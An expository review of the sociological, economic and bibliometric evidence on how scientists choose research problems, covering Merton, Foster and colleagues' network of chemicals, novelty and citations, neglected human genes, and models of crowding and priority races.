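# How scientists choose their research problems: the empirical evidence

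## What is problem choice, and how can it be studied?

Problem choice is a scientist's decision to work on one question rather than another. Researchers have time for only a few of the open questions in their field, and together their choices determine what scientists learn and what they never investigate. Sociologists have written about the subject since the 1930s. Economists came to it later, as did bibliometricians, who analyse publication records statistically. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025) reviewed this work in *Research topic choice* and found it scattered across several literatures, some theoretical, some based on large databases and some on scientists' reports about themselves.

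### Field, topic, problem and method

In 1946 Joshua Lederberg, a medical student on leave from Columbia University, went to Edward Tatum's laboratory at Yale to find out whether bacteria can exchange genes. Most biologists thought that a bacterium divides in two and passes on its genes unmixed. Lederberg mixed strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that had each lost the ability to make certain nutrients, and looked for descendants that could make all of them. He found some, and shared the 1958 Nobel Prize in medicine for the work.

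That decision combined choices of field, topic, problem and method. Lederberg's field was genetics. His topic, the broader subject of his problem, was heredity in bacteria. His problem was whether two bacterial cells can combine their genes, and his method was to cross nutritional mutants. Any of these choices can easily change without the others. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück had taken up the same topic three years earlier with a different problem, whether bacteria mutate before or only after they meet a virus that kills them. Lederberg's method was older than his problem, since Tatum and George Beadle had developed nutritional mutants for work on bread mould.

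How much freedom scientists have depends on whether they are choosing a field, a topic or a problem. *Most Academics Don't Choose Their Specialty* (2026), a blog post by 4gravitons, a former scientist turned journalist, describes young researchers who looked for positions where they had the qualifications and some useful contacts, with interest in the topic "at best a distant third". It also describes doctoral students in the European Union applying for specific projects that come with their own funding. This is one person's impression, and it concerns the choice of fields and topics. A student who enters a specialty by accident may still be free to choose problems within it.

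However, a subject that a scientist enters by accident tends to become hard to leave. In *Who Decides a Scientist's Research Agenda?*, the sociologist Schimank (2025) describes researchers who acquire preferences and skills together, from their student years on, so that leaving a subject means giving up both. Reviewers of job applications, articles and grant proposals then associate the researcher with a known profile and distrust anything outside it. Schimank counts questions, theories and methods as parts of a topic, because a scientist who cannot use a preferred method has lost freedom even if still free to pursue the question. Measurement still requires separate names for levels such as problem and topic, because most studies of publications detect topics. If Lederberg had moved to a new problem within bacterial genetics, such a study might well have recorded no change.

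Research taste is a researcher's judgement, often hard to put into words, of which problems are worth working on. Economists use "taste for science" to mean something else, how much a scientist values publication, peer recognition and the freedom to choose projects in a job. *Problem Finding and Problem Invention*, a text on creativity, distinguishes two skills within research taste, problem finding (picking the most important and tractable problems out of many) and problem invention (seeing such problems where other people do not).

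Lederberg's decision looks like problem invention. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, asked why nobody had discovered bacterial mating sooner. They called the discovery "postmature", meaning that in retrospect it came late, and argued that this was partly because scientists had avoided the problem as disreputable and prone to error. So taste is partly collective, and a whole field can misjudge which questions are respectable. People credit Lederberg with good taste because the bacteria did exchange genes, but to know whether he judged well or was lucky, one would have to know how many others chose equally unlikely problems and found nothing.

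### How the question entered sociology

Many scientists have regarded the choice of research problem as their own affair. *The Republic of Science*, a 1962 essay by the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi, is a well-known statement of this view. Polanyi argued that scientists choose their problems freely, each by personal judgement, and that they are in fact cooperating when they do so.

The American sociologist Robert Merton had questioned the premise a generation earlier, in *Science, Technology and Society in Seventeenth-Century England* (1938), where he asked whether the choice of problems was "a wholly personal concern" or whether social forces limited and guided it. *The Three Merton Theses* (Enebakk, 2007) traces the question to Hyman Levy, a British mathematician who had discussed science and society with the biologist Julian Huxley for a 1934 book. Huxley toured British laboratories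 for the same book and found, to his surprise, that half of their work served industry and another quarter served the military.

Merton went through about two thousand articles in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* from 1665 to 1702. He tracked how attention shifted between sciences and between problems within each science, and he argued that much English research of the period served economic and military needs. His best example was longitude, since sailors had no good way to find their east–west position at sea. One possible method used the position of the Moon, but it required a theory of the Moon's motion, which Newton supplied.

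According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on Merton's work, he held that outside needs may suggest general types of problem. Work on those problems then raises further, "derivative" ones, which take up most of scientists' attention over short periods. He did not think, for example, that navigation dictated Newton's mathematics. On this view, trade and war influence the topic more than the specific problem.

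A count like Merton's can show that an article dealt with something useful to navigators, but not that its author chose the subject for that reason. Enebakk reports that Merton drew this distinction in a 1939 article, where he criticised the historian George Clark for confusing scientists' motivation with the structural determinants of their behaviour. For example, an astronomer may be motivated purely by curiosity but work in a country that funds observatories because it has a navy.

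Readers largely passed over this half of the book. Merton estimated in 1970 that nine in ten discussions of it had centred on the chapters about Puritanism and science. Harriet Zuckerman, a sociologist at Columbia, argued in *The Other Merton Thesis* (1989) that this was partly because the neglected argument had no scholarly constituency. She had already taken up problem choice in a 1978 article, "Theory Choice and Problem Choice in Science". Theory choice means deciding which of several rival explanations to accept, while problem choice means deciding what to investigate. Philosophers of science had long debated how scientists should choose between theories, but Kleiner (1993), in *A Methodology for Problem Choice*, found that they still generally neglected the principles that guide the choice of problems.

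Deciding whether to pursue a problem calls for different reasons than deciding whether to believe a result. Biologists could examine Lederberg's colonies before deciding whether to believe him. Lederberg had to decide whether to look before there were any colonies, so he could only consider how much an answer would matter, how likely he was to get one, and how much time he would lose if he failed.

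John Ziman, a physicist who wrote on the social organisation of science, published an essay called "The Problem of 'Problem Choice'" in 1987. He later argued, as Times Higher Education reported, that the choice had passed from scientists to their funders, and that policy talk of foresight, priorities and accountability was really about problem choice. He accepted that the resulting science might be better and more relevant, but he worried that a few wild conjectures would never be pursued.

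Schimank's description of German professors falls between Polanyi's and Ziman's accounts. Nobody can formally order a professor to take up a topic, but the law can forbid certain kinds of research, and other pressures also affect what professors study. A professor who teaches nine hours a week and has a two-year grant instead of a three-year one will drop problems that need long uninterrupted work, often without anyone having intended this.

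### Tradition, risk and standing

In a 1959 lecture, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described an "essential tension" between tradition and innovation. Scientists need a firm grounding in an established way of working to recognise a result that breaks the pattern, but they also need to be ready to abandon that way of working. Kuhn thought that a successful scientist must often have both attitudes at once.

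Later researchers treated this as a choice between strategies with different odds. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, tested a version in which incremental work brings the steady publications a career requires, while a risky new direction fails more often but can win great recognition. Schimank suggests that risk and reward should go together because the questions a scientific community ranks as most important are often also the most difficult. Lederberg could take his risk fairly easily because he had a place in medical school to return to.

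In 1975 the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a less flattering account, describing science as a competition for authority. He treated every choice of subject or method as partly an investment in one's standing. The return is symbolic capital, meaning recognition from peers who are also rivals. *The Evaluation Gap in Astronomy* (2021) applies the idea to astronomers who publish to secure priority (credit for being first). Bourdieu distinguished succession, in which a newcomer builds a predictable career on work that established figures approve, from subversion, in which the newcomer tries to change what counts as good work. This distinction closely resembles Kuhn's between tradition and innovation, though Kuhn was concerned with what a science needs in order to advance and Bourdieu with what a scientist stands to gain.

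Bourdieu's account may explain too much, because almost any choice fits it. A safe project can be interpreted as seeking standing by succession, and a risky one as seeking it by subversion. The account becomes testable if researchers measure standing independently, for instance by citations, and check whether scientists pick the projects that would bring the most of it. Scientists' reports of their motives are less helpful, because Bourdieu did not suppose that they calculate. He held that long training gives them a feel for which subjects will bring standing, and that they may experience this feel simply as interest, so a sincere report of curiosity is no evidence against him. His view is also unwelcome as an account of research taste, because the trained sense that a problem is worth working on could be partly a sense of what colleagues will reward.

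### The kinds of evidence and their limits

Publication records give the widest coverage. Databases hold millions of papers with their dates, authors, subject terms and references, so an analyst can follow a discipline over decades. But the records contain only projects that were published, a limit that Foster and colleagues acknowledge in their own data, and this can badly distort estimates of what scientists choose to work on. Suppose that 100 scientists begin safe projects and 50 begin risky ones, and that 90% of the safe projects but only 30% of the risky ones end in a paper. The database will then hold 90 safe papers and 15 risky ones, so risky projects will account for only a seventh of the papers even though a third of the scientists chose them.

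More generally, let *r* be the share of projects that are risky, and let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that a risky and a safe project reach print. The risky share among published papers is then

*rp* / (*rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*),

which is smaller than *r* whenever *p* is smaller than *q*. An analyst who has only the papers knows neither probability and cannot work back from the papers to the choices. The alternatives are missing too. A biologist who thought of bacterial mating in 1935 and let the idea drop would have left no trace in any database.

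An observer in the laboratory could have watched that happen and heard the reasons at the time. But a sociologist who spends two years in one laboratory learns mainly about that laboratory. Interviews reach more people but depend on memory, and people recall their choices already knowing how they turned out. Lederberg's reflections with Zuckerman appeared forty years after the experiment, when everyone knew that he had been right. Interviewers also tend to meet the people who stayed in science. The journalist behind 4gravitons remarks that his interviewees are "by and large survivors". There are also few interview studies. *Analysis of the Actual Scientific Inquiries of Physicists I*, a study of what moves physicists to begin a piece of research, found little earlier work of the kind.

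Surveys put the same questions to hundreds or thousands of researchers, which makes the answers comparable, but the wording of a question can suggest an answer. To avoid this, *Optimists at Heart* (2022), a survey of researchers who work on AI for games, asked people to explain a recent paper in their own words before showing them any list of motives. Around half mentioned personal interest in the topic. Even with an open question, respondents still want to look good, and curiosity is the motive the public expects of a scientist. A survey alone also cannot show whether people who cite curiosity choose different problems from people who admit to ambition.

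Natural experiments provide stronger evidence about causes. They compare researchers affected by an outside change with researchers who were not. Economists, for example, have used the sudden deaths of leading scientists to study who enters a subject after its dominant figure has gone. If the two groups were on similar paths beforehand, a later difference between them is probably due to the change. The method is limited to changes that happen to have occurred and the fields in which they occurred. A measured shift in topics also doesn't show whether people moved out of interest, for money or because a referee was no longer blocking their work.

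In a hypothetical-choice study, the investigator invents the options. Scientists might choose between two imaginary grants, one larger and one longer, or between a safe project and a risky one. From many such answers, the investigator estimates how much of one feature they would give up for another. The investigator knows which alternative each scientist rejected, which publication records cannot show. But the choice has no consequences for the scientist, who won't have to explain to a hiring committee why a risky project led to no publications for three years. The method also misses whatever skill goes into thinking of a problem, because the investigator supplies the projects.

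These methods do not always give the same answer. Xiang and colleagues list the discrepancy between scientists' self-reported motives and their observed behaviour among the gaps in the research, along with the costs of entering or switching topics and the causal mechanisms that link topics to rewards. Scientists may misdescribe their motives, to themselves as well as to others. They may also describe them correctly but have little room to act on them because of money, equipment or referees. Or the two kinds of study may measure different things, because a scientist who explains a choice is usually thinking of a problem, while the database records a topic. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask scientists for their reasons before a project begins and then follow all of them, including those whose projects come to nothing.

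## How often do scientists choose the safe problem?

The best-known attempt to count safe and risky research is Foster and colleagues' study of biomedical chemistry. Earlier articles had already reported about six in seven of the chemical relationships in their data. This is good evidence that most published work in the field is incremental, but weaker evidence that scientists choose cautiously, because the published record omits failed projects and a repeated relationship is only a rough sign of a safe problem.

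### Five strategies on a network of chemicals

The data come from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles in which the US National Library of Medicine records the chemicals each article deals with. Foster and colleagues used 6,455,756 abstracts from 1934 to 2008, each with at least two chemicals, to build a network with chemicals as nodes. If two chemicals appear in the same article, a link between them enters the network the following year and stays there. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and almost 85 million links.

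The researchers then divided the network into clusters, groups of chemicals that often appear together and roughly correspond to subfields. Their method imagines a walker moving at random along the links, and puts chemicals in the same cluster if the walker tends to linger among them. Each link in a new article then represents one of five strategies:

- a jump, which involves a chemical new to the network
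- a new consolidation, the first link between two known chemicals in the same cluster
- a new bridge, the first link between two known chemicals in different clusters
- a repeat consolidation, a known link within a cluster
- a repeat bridge, a known link between clusters

For example, a 2007 article showed that a short peptide called NAP protects nerve cells against the poison kainic acid. Both chemicals belonged to the same neurobiology cluster, and no earlier article had linked them, so this was a new consolidation. A second article on the same pair would be a repeat consolidation.

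Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of links were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals and 1.8% were jumps. Repeats therefore outnumbered other links about six to one. This is a ratio of links, not of scientists or articles, although UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes scientists as six times more likely to do repeat research. An article with ten chemicals has 45 links, one for each pair. If one chemical is new and the other nine have all appeared together before, nine links are jumps and 36 are repeats. Four-fifths of the article's links are then repeats, even though its authors may have discovered a molecule.

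The shares hardly changed over the period, although scientists had many more untried links to choose from. The number of chemicals in MEDLINE grew about tenfold between 1980 and 2008, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of chemicals. Untried links outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008.

To interpret this, Foster and colleagues modelled an imaginary scientist who draws links at random from those available, with weights that make some kinds more attractive than others. The probability of a repeat is

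*P*(repeat) = *ρR* / (*νN* + *ρR* + *J*),

where *R* is the number of repeat opportunities, *N* the number of untried links between known chemicals and *J* the number of possible jumps. The weights *ρ* and *ν* measure the pull of repeats and of new links. If *N* grows much faster than *R* while the published shares stay the same, *ρ* has to rise relative to *ν*, and in the fitted model it rose steeply. The authors concluded that scientists had become more focused on established knowledge. But the rise follows almost automatically from steady shares and a growing stock of untried pairs, so it shows growing caution only if many of those pairs were worth trying.

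These figures are from the 2013 preprint. The 2015 version in the *American Sociological Review* has the same main results. In its abstract, Foster and colleagues again describe a stable mix of strategies in which risky ones are rare. UChicago Medicine gives the same six-to-one ratio, and PsyPost's *Pressure to publish or perish may discourage innovative research, UCLA study suggests* (2015) reports a database of the same size.

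### Does a new direction pay?

When one strategy was a tenth as common as another, articles using the rarer one received about 2.3 more citations on average in their first three years. Their citation counts also varied more, which is why Foster and colleagues regarded rare strategies as risky.

To find out whether the extra citations make up for the risk, they sorted whole articles into repeat projects, new projects (at least one new link but no new chemical) and jump projects (at least one new chemical). The mean citation counts were 8.38, 11.00 and 12.90. A project that never reaches print earns no citations, so the expected return is the chance of publication multiplied by the mean. For a scientist who cares only about average citations, a new project is as good as a repeat when

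*p*(new) × 11.00 = *p*(repeat) × 8.38,

that is, when it succeeds 0.76 times as often. The same calculation for a jump gives 0.65. If 90% of repeat projects succeed, a new project therefore needs a success rate of about 69% and a jump about 59%. A new project that succeeds only half the time would earn 5.5 citations on average, against 7.5 for the repeat.

Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that new projects succeed so often, and concluded that repetition probably earns more citations on average. This is a judgement, since they had no data on failures. The calculation also assumes that all projects take the same time and that failed ones produce nothing. It therefore overstates the return on new directions if they take three years and a repeat takes one, but understates it if a team that fails to find a new relationship can still publish on the known ones.

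Foster and colleagues argued that some scientists forgo the greater rewards of repetition and risk other strategies for a chance at exceptional success. They examined 241,176 articles that 7,594 winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had published in the 30 years before their awards. The winners' articles contained more jumps and more new consolidations than articles overall. The difference was small in absolute terms but substantial relative to how rare these strategies are. The most cited articles showed a similar pattern.

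This comparison shows that novelty and prizes go together. But it starts with prizewinners, so it can't show how many other scientists took the same risks and won nothing. It also doesn't show whether the winners had prizes in mind. The paper leaves open whether high achievers start risky projects more often, are better at judging them or are luckier.

A scientific community could in principle reward scientists for taking such gambles. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* uses a theoretical model to suggest why it doesn't. Colleagues can't directly observe how risky a project was or how hard someone worked on it. When a project produces nothing, they can't easily tell whether it was ambitious or the scientist didn't work hard enough, so they reward results.

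### What caution costs a field

A strategy can be sensible for each scientist and still slow down the field. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) used a similar network to estimate this slowdown. Ball's *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* reports that they described the choice of research topic with five parameters, such as how strongly scientists prefer molecules that already have many links. They measured efficiency by the number of experiments needed to uncover a given proportion of the links now known.

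Biomedical scientists mostly worked on or near central, well-studied molecules, and this preference grew stronger over time. Rzhetsky and his colleagues tried thousands of alternative strategies on a supercomputer. In the more efficient ones, by contrast, experiments became riskier and tested more distant connections as the field matured. Rzhetsky told UChicago Medicine that concentrating on a small part of the network works in a new field, where many experiments have a good chance of revealing a link. In a mature field, most of the nearby links have already been found and each further one takes more effort.

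The researchers also found that publishing failed experiments would speed up discovery, because other teams would not repeat them. This benefit doesn't depend on scientists taking more risks.

However, the measure of efficiency is narrow. The network to be uncovered consists of links that scientists eventually published, so a true relationship that nobody has found cannot count. The measure also treats all experiments alike, regardless of how much people would learn from them. Ball points out that working out how a known drug acts can be very useful without adding any link. The simulation supports the claim that scientists would map this network faster by spreading out, but it doesn't test whether they would also produce more cures or better explanations.

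### Recognition that comes late

Foster and colleagues counted citations over three years, which may be too short a period for novel work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 articles from 2001, across all disciplines, for 15 years. They treated a paper as novel if its reference list brought together two journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. Each new pair counts for more if the journals are far apart:

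novelty = sum over new pairs of (1 − similarity of the two journals).

Two journals are similar if papers tend to cite them alongside the same other journals.

One of their examples is a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann, who put a slicing device inside an electron microscope so it could photograph brain tissue layer by layer. The paper cited 19 journals in the database, which make 171 pairs. Nine pairs were new, and each combined *Nature Materials* with a journal in neuroscience, cell biology or physiology. This put the paper in the most novel 1% of its field, but it did not enter the most cited 1% in biology until 2012.

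Only 11% of all papers made any new combination, and more than half of those made just one. Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% for its subject. After 15 years, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% than comparable papers with no new combination. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has about a 1.6% chance, so a big success remains unlikely. Highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds of landing in the least cited tenth rather than in the middle.

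Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first two years, and became clearly more likely only from the fourth year. Most of their eventual success came from citations in other fields. They also appeared in journals with impact factors (average recent citations per article) about 17% lower than those of comparable papers. A committee that judges researchers by recent citations and journal rank will therefore tend to undervalue such work. Reviewers also often rate novel grant proposals lower.

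Counting citations over a longer period probably doesn't make the gamble in Foster and colleagues' calculation worthwhile on average. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers received about 16% more citations over 15 years than comparable papers. At that rate, a highly novel project would have to succeed about 0.86 times as often as an ordinary one to break even, a stricter threshold than 0.76 or 0.65. These thresholds are not strictly comparable, because the two studies measure novelty differently and Wang and colleagues adjusted for field, team size and number of references. Still, the reward for novelty seems to lie mainly in the small chance of a very large success.

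### Is a new combination a new idea?

These results depend on what counts as novel, and researchers disagree about that. In *The geography of novel and atypical research*, Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) list measures based on journals, chemicals, keywords, concepts found in the text and statistically derived topics. Some researchers count only combinations that nobody has made before, while others also count rare ones.

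In a 2013 study of 17.9 million papers, Brian Uzzi and colleagues compared how often pairs of journals appeared together in reference lists with how often they would by chance. Papers that combined mostly conventional pairs with a few very unusual ones were the most successful. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (2019) reports that these papers were nearly twice as likely as others to be unusually highly cited. Many of the most successful papers thus seem to have been mostly traditional, with a small novel part, which fits poorly with the idea that scientists choose between a safe project and a risky one.

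Other measures give less encouraging results for novelty. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues looked for unusual pairs of medical subject terms and, as Wang and colleagues report, found that papers with such pairs drew citations from a wider range of fields but fewer citations overall. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) used a large language model to judge whether 15,322 articles in *Nature Communications* were new in theory, method or results. Articles new only in their results received more citations than articles new in all three respects. But the model put more than 98% of the articles into these two groups, which suggests that it separated kinds of novelty rather coarsely.

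Another weakness of Wang and colleagues' own measure is that it could make novelty look more rewarding than it is. To leave out trivial combinations, they counted a new pair of journals only if another paper reused it within three years, which removes some of the novel papers that nobody followed up. In an appendix, they tested how much their main results depended on this condition.

The break-even calculation requires a citation premium for novelty, but by at least one measure, novel papers receive fewer citations. If the premium is smaller than Foster and colleagues estimated, scientists who care about citations have even more reason to repeat.

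### Is a repeated link a cautious choice?

The most obvious gap in the evidence is that it leaves out failed projects. Suppose, for simplicity, that each link is a separate project. New links and jumps make up 14.2% of published links. If attempts at them are half as likely to be published as repeats, they make up about 25% of attempts, and if they are a third as likely, about 33%. Repeats would remain the majority unless attempts at something new were less than about a sixth as likely to be published. So the conclusion that most work is incremental is fairly secure, although repeats' 85.8% share of published links probably overstates their share of attempts.

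The unknown failure rate also affects the break-even argument, in the opposite direction. If new projects fail very often, they are a poor way to earn citations, but scientists must then be attempting many more of them than they publish. Foster and colleagues can't easily claim both that new projects rarely succeed and that the published shares closely reflect what scientists try.

Appearing in the same article is also a crude sign of a relationship. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats incidental pairs the same as the pair an article is about. Repeated links are not always safe, either. A large clinical trial of a known drug against a known target may take years and fail, while a laboratory that tests a new compound against a routine panel of proteins can create several new links with little risk.

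The 181,078 chemicals in the network make about 16 billion possible pairs, and most are surely not worth an experiment. Foster and colleagues accept this, but argue that scientists were still missing opportunities even if an overwhelming share of the untried pairs could be ruled out in advance. The counts alone do not establish that. Between 1983 and 2008, the ratio of untried to known links rose about 8.5-fold. If the share of untried pairs worth testing fell by the same factor, the number worth testing grew only as fast as the number of known links. The share could have fallen that much if many of the newly catalogued chemicals were obscure, but nobody has measured it.

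Evidence from another subject supports both readings. He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, studied three decades of discoveries about interactions between genes and between proteins in baker's yeast. They found that researchers preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation, but also that important subjects tend to attract study earlier, so the neglect of others is partly justified. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* similarly found that scientists connect only a small and fairly steady percentage of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases. It lists lack of resources, lack of interest and negative results as possible reasons, but could not separate their effects.

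Finally, repetition can be valuable because published claims are often wrong. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans checked published claims about how drugs affect genes against a large set of automated experiments. Claims reported in several papers held up 45.5% more often than expected by chance, compared with 19% for claims from a single paper. But claims were less likely to hold up when they came from communities with overlapping authors and similar methods. If the many studies of a popular molecule come from a few connected groups, they may add much less certainty than the same number of independent studies would.

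## Why do effort and citations concentrate on a few subjects and papers?

Biomedical scientists' preference for familiar molecules is especially clear in research on human genes and the proteins they encode. Until about 2000, nobody had a full list of these genes, which was enough to explain why most were neglected. The Human Genome Project then supplied the list, but researchers mostly stayed with the genes they already knew. This concentration could result from researchers imitating one another, agreeing about which genes matter, or choosing genes they had the tools to study.

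### Human genes after the genome

In a 2011 *Nature* article, "Too many roads not taken", the Toronto biochemist Aled Edwards and five colleagues counted publications on families of human proteins that matter for drug discovery. According to BioWorld, more than 75% of research on human proteins still focused on the 10% that scientists knew about before the human genome was mapped.

*The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (2011), a companion preprint by the same team (Isserlin, Bader and colleagues), gives figures for the 518 human protein kinases, enzymes that regulate other proteins by attaching phosphate to them. The 50 that were most popular in 2002, when the full list appeared, accounted for 84% of the kinase literature up to that year and still 74% in 2009. The 300 least popular received 5% in 2009. Three little-studied kinases, BRAF, PINK1 and LRRK2, attracted much more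 research, though, after geneticists linked them to human disease.

The team's evidence about tools comes from nuclear receptors, a family of 48 proteins that switch genes on or off in response to hormones and other small molecules. Researchers discovered about 30 of them in the mid-1990s, without knowing what activated them. Drug companies tried to make chemical probes (compounds that activate or block one particular protein) for all of them and succeeded for some. By 2009, each of the 19 most studied receptors had a good probe on the market, compared with two of the other 29. Publications on a receptor also tended to increase when its probe came out. Researchers often first became interested in a receptor because of a genetic link to disease, but the probes seemed to matter more in the long run.

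Isserlin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate causation from correlation. A supplier has more reason to sell a probe for a receptor that many laboratories already study, so a receptor's popularity could partly explain why probes exist for it. The timing makes this unlikely to be the full explanation.

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, used 430 chemical, physical and biological features to try to predict how many publications each of 12,948 human genes had. The rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.64, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 unrelated ones. They did almost as well with just 15 features, including the gene's length, the abundance of its RNA and protein, the protein's charge and the gene's sensitivity to mutation. Scientists had already suspected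 that all 15 affect how easy a gene is to study by traditional methods. For example, an abundant protein is easier to detect.

Genes that were easy to study early on also continued to receive more attention. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Spending by the US National Institutes of Health followed a similar pattern. The team's main model predicted spending on each gene with a rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.43 for predictions based only on known links between genes and diseases.

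Stoeger and colleagues did find that the most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show certain signs of importance, such as a known association with a human trait. They concluded that attention was disproportionate, because the most studied genes received about 13 times as much of it. But the first ratio only measures how often genes show a sign of importance, and a gene that shows one may be slightly more important than a gene that doesn't, or a hundred times more important. The more convincing evidence of neglect is that many promising genes had received hardly any attention, even though laboratories could already study them.

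To find out when understudied genes drop out of research, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, examined 909 studies that tested large numbers of genes at once, so nobody had to pick a gene in advance. Across 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes changed in at least one experiment, and as a group they were about as well studied as human genes in general. The articles' titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of them, and these were much better studied. Limited space in abstracts doesn't explain why authors picked familiar genes. Later articles that cited these studies also mostly kept to well-studied genes.

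Richardson and colleagues found no sign that published work on obscure genes earns fewer citations, which might have explained why researchers avoid these genes. In the wider biomedical literature, articles on less popular genes had tended to receive more citations since 2001, and among large-scale experiments there was no clear relationship. Like the figures for chemicals, these figures omit projects that were never published. If a paper on an obscure gene needs a more striking result to get published, the published ones will look unusually successful. In Akst's *Q&A* for *The Scientist* (2011), Edwards said that reviewers probably ask for much more work when the protein is unknown, and that studying one takes longer anyway. The extra work and time come before publication, so citation counts would not reflect them.

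COVID-19 was a new disease, so researchers had no established set of genes to study for it. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020) found that they still ignored genes identified by genome-wide data if those genes were not already well studied for other reasons. It was too early in the pandemic for the study to determine how important each gene was.

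### How sensible choices produce crowding

Crowding means more researchers on a problem than would produce the most discovery overall. It can happen even if every scientist judges every problem correctly and imitates nobody. Suppose four equally able scientists can each work on one of two problems, worth 10 and 6. If *n* of them work on a problem, the probability that they solve it is 1 − 0.5<sup>*n*</sup>, and they share the credit equally. For a problem worth *V*, each can therefore expect

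*V*(1 − 0.5<sup>*n*</sup>) / *n*.

| Scientists on the problem worth 10 | Scientists on the problem worth 6 | Expected credit for each on the first | Expected credit for each on the second | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.34 | – | 9.38 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.92 | 3.00 | 11.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 12.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.00 | 1.75 | 10.25 |

The total expected value is highest with two scientists on each problem, but that division doesn't last, because a scientist on the smaller problem expects 2.25 and could expect 2.92 by moving to the larger one. After that move, nobody gains by moving again, and the total has fallen to 11.75. The move adds only 1.25 to the expected value of work on the larger problem and takes 1.5 away from the smaller one. The scientist still gains by moving because much of the credit comes at the expense of the two scientists who were already there.

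The loss is only about 2%, so the example shows that crowding can be rational but not that it is serious. We can also infer little from uneven attention alone, because if the second problem were worth 2 instead of 6, three to one would be the best division. To know whether scientists crowd the popular kinases, we would need an independent estimate of what the neglected ones are worth.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher drew a more optimistic conclusion in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990). If all scientists had the same evidence and cared only about finding the truth, they might all pursue the most promising approach, leaving nobody to work on an alternative in case it failed. Scientists who want credit have a reason to try a less promising approach with fewer rivals. This is why the four scientists above don't all choose the problem worth 10.

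Michael Strevens, also a philosopher, defended the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first in "The Role of the Priority Rule in Science" (2003). Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, so he argued that giving the second discoverer nothing encourages scientists to divide their effort well. But the rule wouldn't prevent the crowding in the example. If equally able scientists race for all the credit, each has the same chance of winning, so each can expect the same credit on average as if they shared it equally.

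Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why scientists chase big problems*, modelled a race between scientists of unequal ability. Each can continue with ordinary work or join a race to solve a "hot" problem, one that everyone agrees is important. The expected gain from joining is

*U* = (*h*/*H*)*V* − *F* − *xhd*/*H*,

where *h* is the scientist's own "scientific capital" and *H* the combined capital of everyone in the race. The winner gets credit *V*, joining costs *F*, *d* is the difficulty of the problem, and *x* is the rate at which ordinary work earns credit per unit of capital. The first term is the chance of winning multiplied by the prize. The last is the credit from ordinary work that the scientist gives up during the race, which lasts *d*/*H* on average.

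In their example, Alice, Bob and Carol have capital of 10, 5 and 4, and each must decide whether to try to decipher symbols in Palaeolithic cave art. With *V* = 20, *d* = 5, *F* = 4 and *x* = 1, Alice and Bob gain 6 and 1 by racing each other, and Carol would lose 0.84 by joining them. A race between Alice and Carol would also be stable, but the authors argue that the scientists with the most capital are most likely to enter. On this account, hot problems attract many scientists, and the ablest ones in particular.

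If *n* scientists join, their gains add up to *V* − *xd* − *nF*. Each extra entrant therefore lowers this total by *F* and only makes the answer come sooner. Bob's entry reduces the combined gain from 11 to 7 and the expected wait from 0.5 to 0.33 units of time. That is wasteful if nobody needs the answer quickly, but it might be worthwhile if the question is what causes a new disease. Bergstrom and colleagues accordingly found that more or fewer scientists may enter than would be best for society. They also found that allowing teams to publish partial results does not always speed up the solution. In one of their examples, the weaker team drops out after the first stage, although it would have stayed in a race for the complete answer.

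The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The field's public database, the Protein Data Bank, includes standard measures of each structure's quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, they found that the structures with the most scientific potential attracted more competition, and that teams completed them faster but at lower quality. This pattern was much weaker among publicly funded groups that had less reason to compete for credit. Crowding may therefore reduce the quality of work on important problems as well as draw scientists away from other problems. In *Scooped!*, they found that teams that lost a race still received a substantial share of the citations, so joining a race is less risky than winner-takes-all models imply.

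A dominant scientist can also keep others out of a subfield. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied subfields in which an eminent life scientist died while still active. After the death, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield, and other scientists published more, than in similar subfields whose stars lived on. The newcomers' papers drew on a different literature and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

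Outsiders may have stayed away because they expected hostile reviewers or because they expected to lose to the star. The second reason fits the credit race, since removing a scientist with a large *h* improves everyone else's chance of winning. Either way, the star's presence discouraged them from entering, which is hard to explain if people simply follow the leaders of a field.

### Do large fields get stuck on old papers?

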